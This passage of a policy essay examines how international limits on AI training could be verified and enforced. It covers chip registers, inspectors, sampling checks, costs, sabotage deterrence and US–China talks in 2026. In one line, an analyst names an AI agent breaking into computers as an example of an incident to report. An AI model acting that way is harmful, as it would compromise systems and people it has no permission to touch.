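Once the chips are in known buildings, inspectors can check that nobody moves them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of fences and entrances as highly feasible within two years. Data centres already have guards and cameras, so inspectors could share existing equipment or install their own. American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of each other's missile factories under arms-control treaties.

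Governments cannot yet check what a rival's chips are computing. Satellites can show that the rival has built a large data centre, and perhaps how much power it uses, but not what is running inside. Harack and colleagues propose installing simple devices in data centres to monitor the chips' work. A separate data centre that both sides had inspected and trusted would then check the evidence without revealing either side's secrets to the other.

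Such a check could work by sampling. A developer declares that it used its chips in March to serve customers, and the devices keep a sealed record of the work. The trusted data centre picks pieces of the record at random, repeats the calculations and reports only whether the results match the declaration. If 5 percent of the pieces came from an illegal training run, a sample of 100 would have a more than 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. The sample is useful only if the devices recorded everything and there is no undeclared data centre. A government that wanted to cheat could hide chips, split up the work or disguise it, so inspectors would need several independent kinds of evidence.

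The table sets out how far each part has got. The costs are rough calculations, since nobody has run such a system.

| Part | What exists | What is untested | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Sales records and export licences | A worldwide register that includes chips already sold | Mostly staff and police work |
| Inspectors | Nuclear inspectors as a model | Regular access to a rival's AI data centres | About €150 million a year, if similar to nuclear inspections |
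| Gates and cameras | Normal security at data centres | Joint control by rival governments | Small, because most sites have them |
| Monitoring devices | Designs | Reliable use in large data centres | $31 million for 100,000 chips, at 1% of the chips' price |
| Trusted data centre | Designs | Whether both sides would trust it | $31 million for 1,000 chips, plus the building |
| Controls built into chips | Security features that could be adapted | Resistance to tampering by a government | Years of design work and new chips |

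The nuclear figure is roughly what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) spends from its regular budget on verification at more than 1,300 sites. Ten times as much would still be less than a tenth of what Anthropic alone was spending on compute in early 2026. Verification would therefore be cheap compared with AI development, and most of the cost of a treaty would come from the limit itself. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would forgo useful AI, hurt companies and financial markets, and give up the American lead.

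MIRI's researchers also claim that their draft agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, whereas Harack and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet verify rules about what data centres compute. Aaron Scher worked on both studies. Their conclusions differ largely because of how much intrusion each group would accept. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors stay beside the chips until a better method is ready. Harack and colleagues look for a method that would still work if developers could train across many small sites and the chips were also doing secret military work.

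Five years is long compared with the leads in this industry. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without controlling anyone else, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Governments that want the option of a limit in 2031 would have to start building the equipment before agreeing to use it.

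### Keeping up with better methods

A fixed compute limit gets weaker every year as training methods improve. If they keep improving 2.7-fold a year, then in three years a developer could stay within a limit of 10^24 FLOP and train a model as good as one that now takes about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of GPT-4's training run.

Governments could lower the limit each year to compensate. After five years it would have to be about 140 times lower, at around 7 × 10^21 FLOP. A run of that size would cost about $5,000 at the same rent, and 16 H100s could finish it in five days. Inspectors would have to watch far more groups of chips, each much smaller. At the slower estimate for small runs, 1.35-fold a year, the limit would have to fall only 4.5-fold over five years, and a run at the limit would still cost about $150,000.

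Scher and colleagues at MIRI would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify, and would enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. If the ban slowed the improvement in methods, the compute limit would remain effective for longer. Officials would have to question more people, but without the ban the treaty would need inspectors at more and more sites.

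### Secrets and surveillance

Inspectors who can tell whether a data centre is training a model may also learn how the model works, who its customers are or what the army uses it for. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a method suitable for checking road traffic data might be unacceptable for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula.

The trusted data centre is meant to solve this problem by releasing only the result of each check. It might protect a developer's methods well, but each government would have to believe that the other had not tampered with the chips, the software or the building. Harack and colleagues also advise keeping AI data centres away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors have no reason to enter a military base.

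*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that Soviet refusal to admit inspectors held up arms-control agreements during the Cold War. In the early 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union signed some agreements that relied on satellites, seismographs and spying instead. This approach suited missile silos, which analysts can count in satellite images, but it would work less well for AI because two buildings that look identical may be used for very different work.

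Kurzweil, who was worried about ordinary people's freedom, wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop the advance of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and that even this would probably fail. Rules on chips need much less control, and few people own anything they would cover. A register of expensive machines and inspections of large industrial buildings resemble the controls that democracies already have on nuclear material and aircraft.

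Restricting research comes closer to what he feared. An idea for a better training method can fit in a notebook, so officials would have to watch what researchers work on, publish and perhaps discuss. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, although they think the present race creates more. The agreement's risk would grow over time. They expect the halt might last for decades, and each decade better methods and cheaper chips would put dangerous work within reach of more people.

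A shorter limit on the largest training runs would avoid much of this intrusion. For two or three years, governments might need to watch only the biggest data centres and could leave research unrestricted. But if they had not learned how to make AI safe by then, they would have to choose between widening surveillance and lifting the limit.

### Trade penalties for outsiders

A country can stay outside a limit, keep developing AI, and still benefit from the restraint of others, who bear the economic cost. The economist William Nordhaus studied the same problem in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Even countries that cut nothing benefit from lower carbon emissions, so voluntary climate treaties tend to achieve little.

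Nordhaus proposed that a group of countries agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the group. In his model of the world's main economies, the only stable agreements without a tariff required very small emissions cuts. Even a fairly low tariff could sustain a large group whose members made large cuts, because staying out cost more than joining.

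Each large country that joins the club lowers the tariff needed to persuade the next, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a country gains 10 a year by staying outside an AI agreement, and each percentage point of tariff costs it 1 percent of the value of its exports to members. If it sells them 100 a year, the tariff must exceed 10 percent to make joining worthwhile. If the club grows and buys 300 a year, a tariff of 3.4 percent is enough.

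An AI club could also refuse to sell chips to outsiders. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, countries might accept inspections from an international AI agency to get access to chips that the United States and its allies now control. Unlike a tariff on cars or clothes, a refusal to sell chips would directly slow an outsider's AI training. It would have little effect on a country that makes its own chips.

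In November 2026 Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best that the United States lets them buy, while they tried to develop alternatives. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he thought they were probably many years behind. He was defending the controls, so he had a reason to stress the gap. If he is right, the threat to withhold chips could still matter for years.

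China could also retaliate. It is the largest refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 percent, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. Some of these minerals, such as gallium, are used in electronics. A trade penalty on China would therefore hurt the countries imposing it, as would a penalty on the United States. Nordhaus's method could help China and the United States bring in smaller countries, but it is a poor way for either to force the other to join.

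Countries are already forming rival AI groups. The American-led Pax Silica has 26 signatories and aims to secure AI supply chains and reduce dependence on China. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which soon had 37 members. Neither group limits how fast its members develop AI. Kazakhstan belongs to both, and Australia and Singapore have continued talks with China after signing a Pax Silica declaration. These countries might resist an agreement that made them trade with only one side, but could more easily accept an agreement led by both.

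### Threats of sabotage

Rival governments might deter each other without a treaty by threatening to wreck any project that came too close to superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta. They call this form of deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.

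"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state would try to stop a rival's AI project if it might give the rival permanent dominance or if the rival might lose control of a dangerous system. The state would first spy on the project, then sabotage it secretly or with cyberattacks, and could finally bomb the data centres. Knowing this, each state would see little point in racing for dominance. The paper recommends that states make clear what would provoke an attack and build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

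Sabotage deters cheating by removing the gain, an advantage over a penalty that comes after the cheater has won. But it has to be reliable. Suppose a project costs 20 and superintelligence is worth 100 to the state that builds it. The project is worth starting unless rivals have more than an 80 percent chance of stopping it. If superintelligence is worth 400 to that state, the threshold rises to 95 percent.

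Timing makes enforcing an AI limit by force much harder than nuclear deterrence. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack because its submarines will survive. But to stop a rival's AI project, it has to act before the project succeeds, without knowing how close that is. It may lose its chance by waiting too long, or start a war over an ordinary commercial model by acting on a false alarm. The rival could also copy its model to several sites, so destroying one data centre might only delay the project.

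Nuclear-armed states would also have to believe the threat. Bombing a data centre inside the United States or China could start a war that is worse than losing the race. Secret sabotage is less likely to cause a war, but it is a weaker deterrent because the victim may think the project failed on its own.

MIRI's draft also lets the coalition disrupt an outsider's attempt to build superintelligence if sanctions fail. A treaty would make that threat less dangerous because everyone would know in advance which training runs were forbidden, and inspectors could show that a country was complying before anyone attacked it. Without inspections, a compliant government would have no good way to reassure a fearful rival.

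### Where US–China talks stand

On 25 September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. China confirmed it the next day under the name "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which describe almost the same thing: an exchange of views on risks and benefits, another meeting in the autumn, and the channel for reporting incidents.

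The channel still needs a lot of work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents to share. He suggested that one could be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

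Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, which is the presidents' clearest reported promise. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Harack and colleagues rate rules for AI weapons among the hardest to verify, even after five years of work, because armies will not let a rival examine their weapons, so neither president can check whether the other is keeping the promise.

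In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's dangers and keep it under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's account of the meeting describes no specific way to do so. Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. That would include a treaty like MIRI's, so the American position is currently a more explicit obstacle than the Chinese one. Xi's general support for rules is untested because nobody has asked him to accept a limit on Chinese training runs.

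Chinese officials and newspapers objected to the American proposals to slow down. Amodei's September essay also asked the US government to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman accused him of "fearmongering", and that the state-run *Global Times* called his essay a "Cold War playbook". *China Daily* compared the plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*.

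These newspapers speak for a government that wants the chips, but their objection has some merit. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American organisation, asked what cooperation would look like if the United States wanted China's help with safety while restricting its access to computing power. A limit that leaves China permanently behind would repeat a weakness of the Baruch Plan for nuclear weapons. Amodei could reply that chip controls give the United States something to offer, since it could promise to sell China more chips if China accepted inspections. He did not propose this exchange, and many American officials would oppose it.

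China shares at least one of Amodei's concerns. On 14 September, two days after his essay, a Chinese standards body warned in a published framework that AI was tending towards "recursive self-improvement" and might develop faster than people could foresee or control. Officials in both countries now describe the same danger in public, which gives them something concrete to discuss in the dialogue.

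The dispute over chips has since grown worse. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Enforcing such rules requires data-centre operators to know who is using their chips. A treaty would require much of the same information, but China is unlikely to help collect it while the purpose is to hold back Chinese companies.

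Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariffs were the main unresolved issue.
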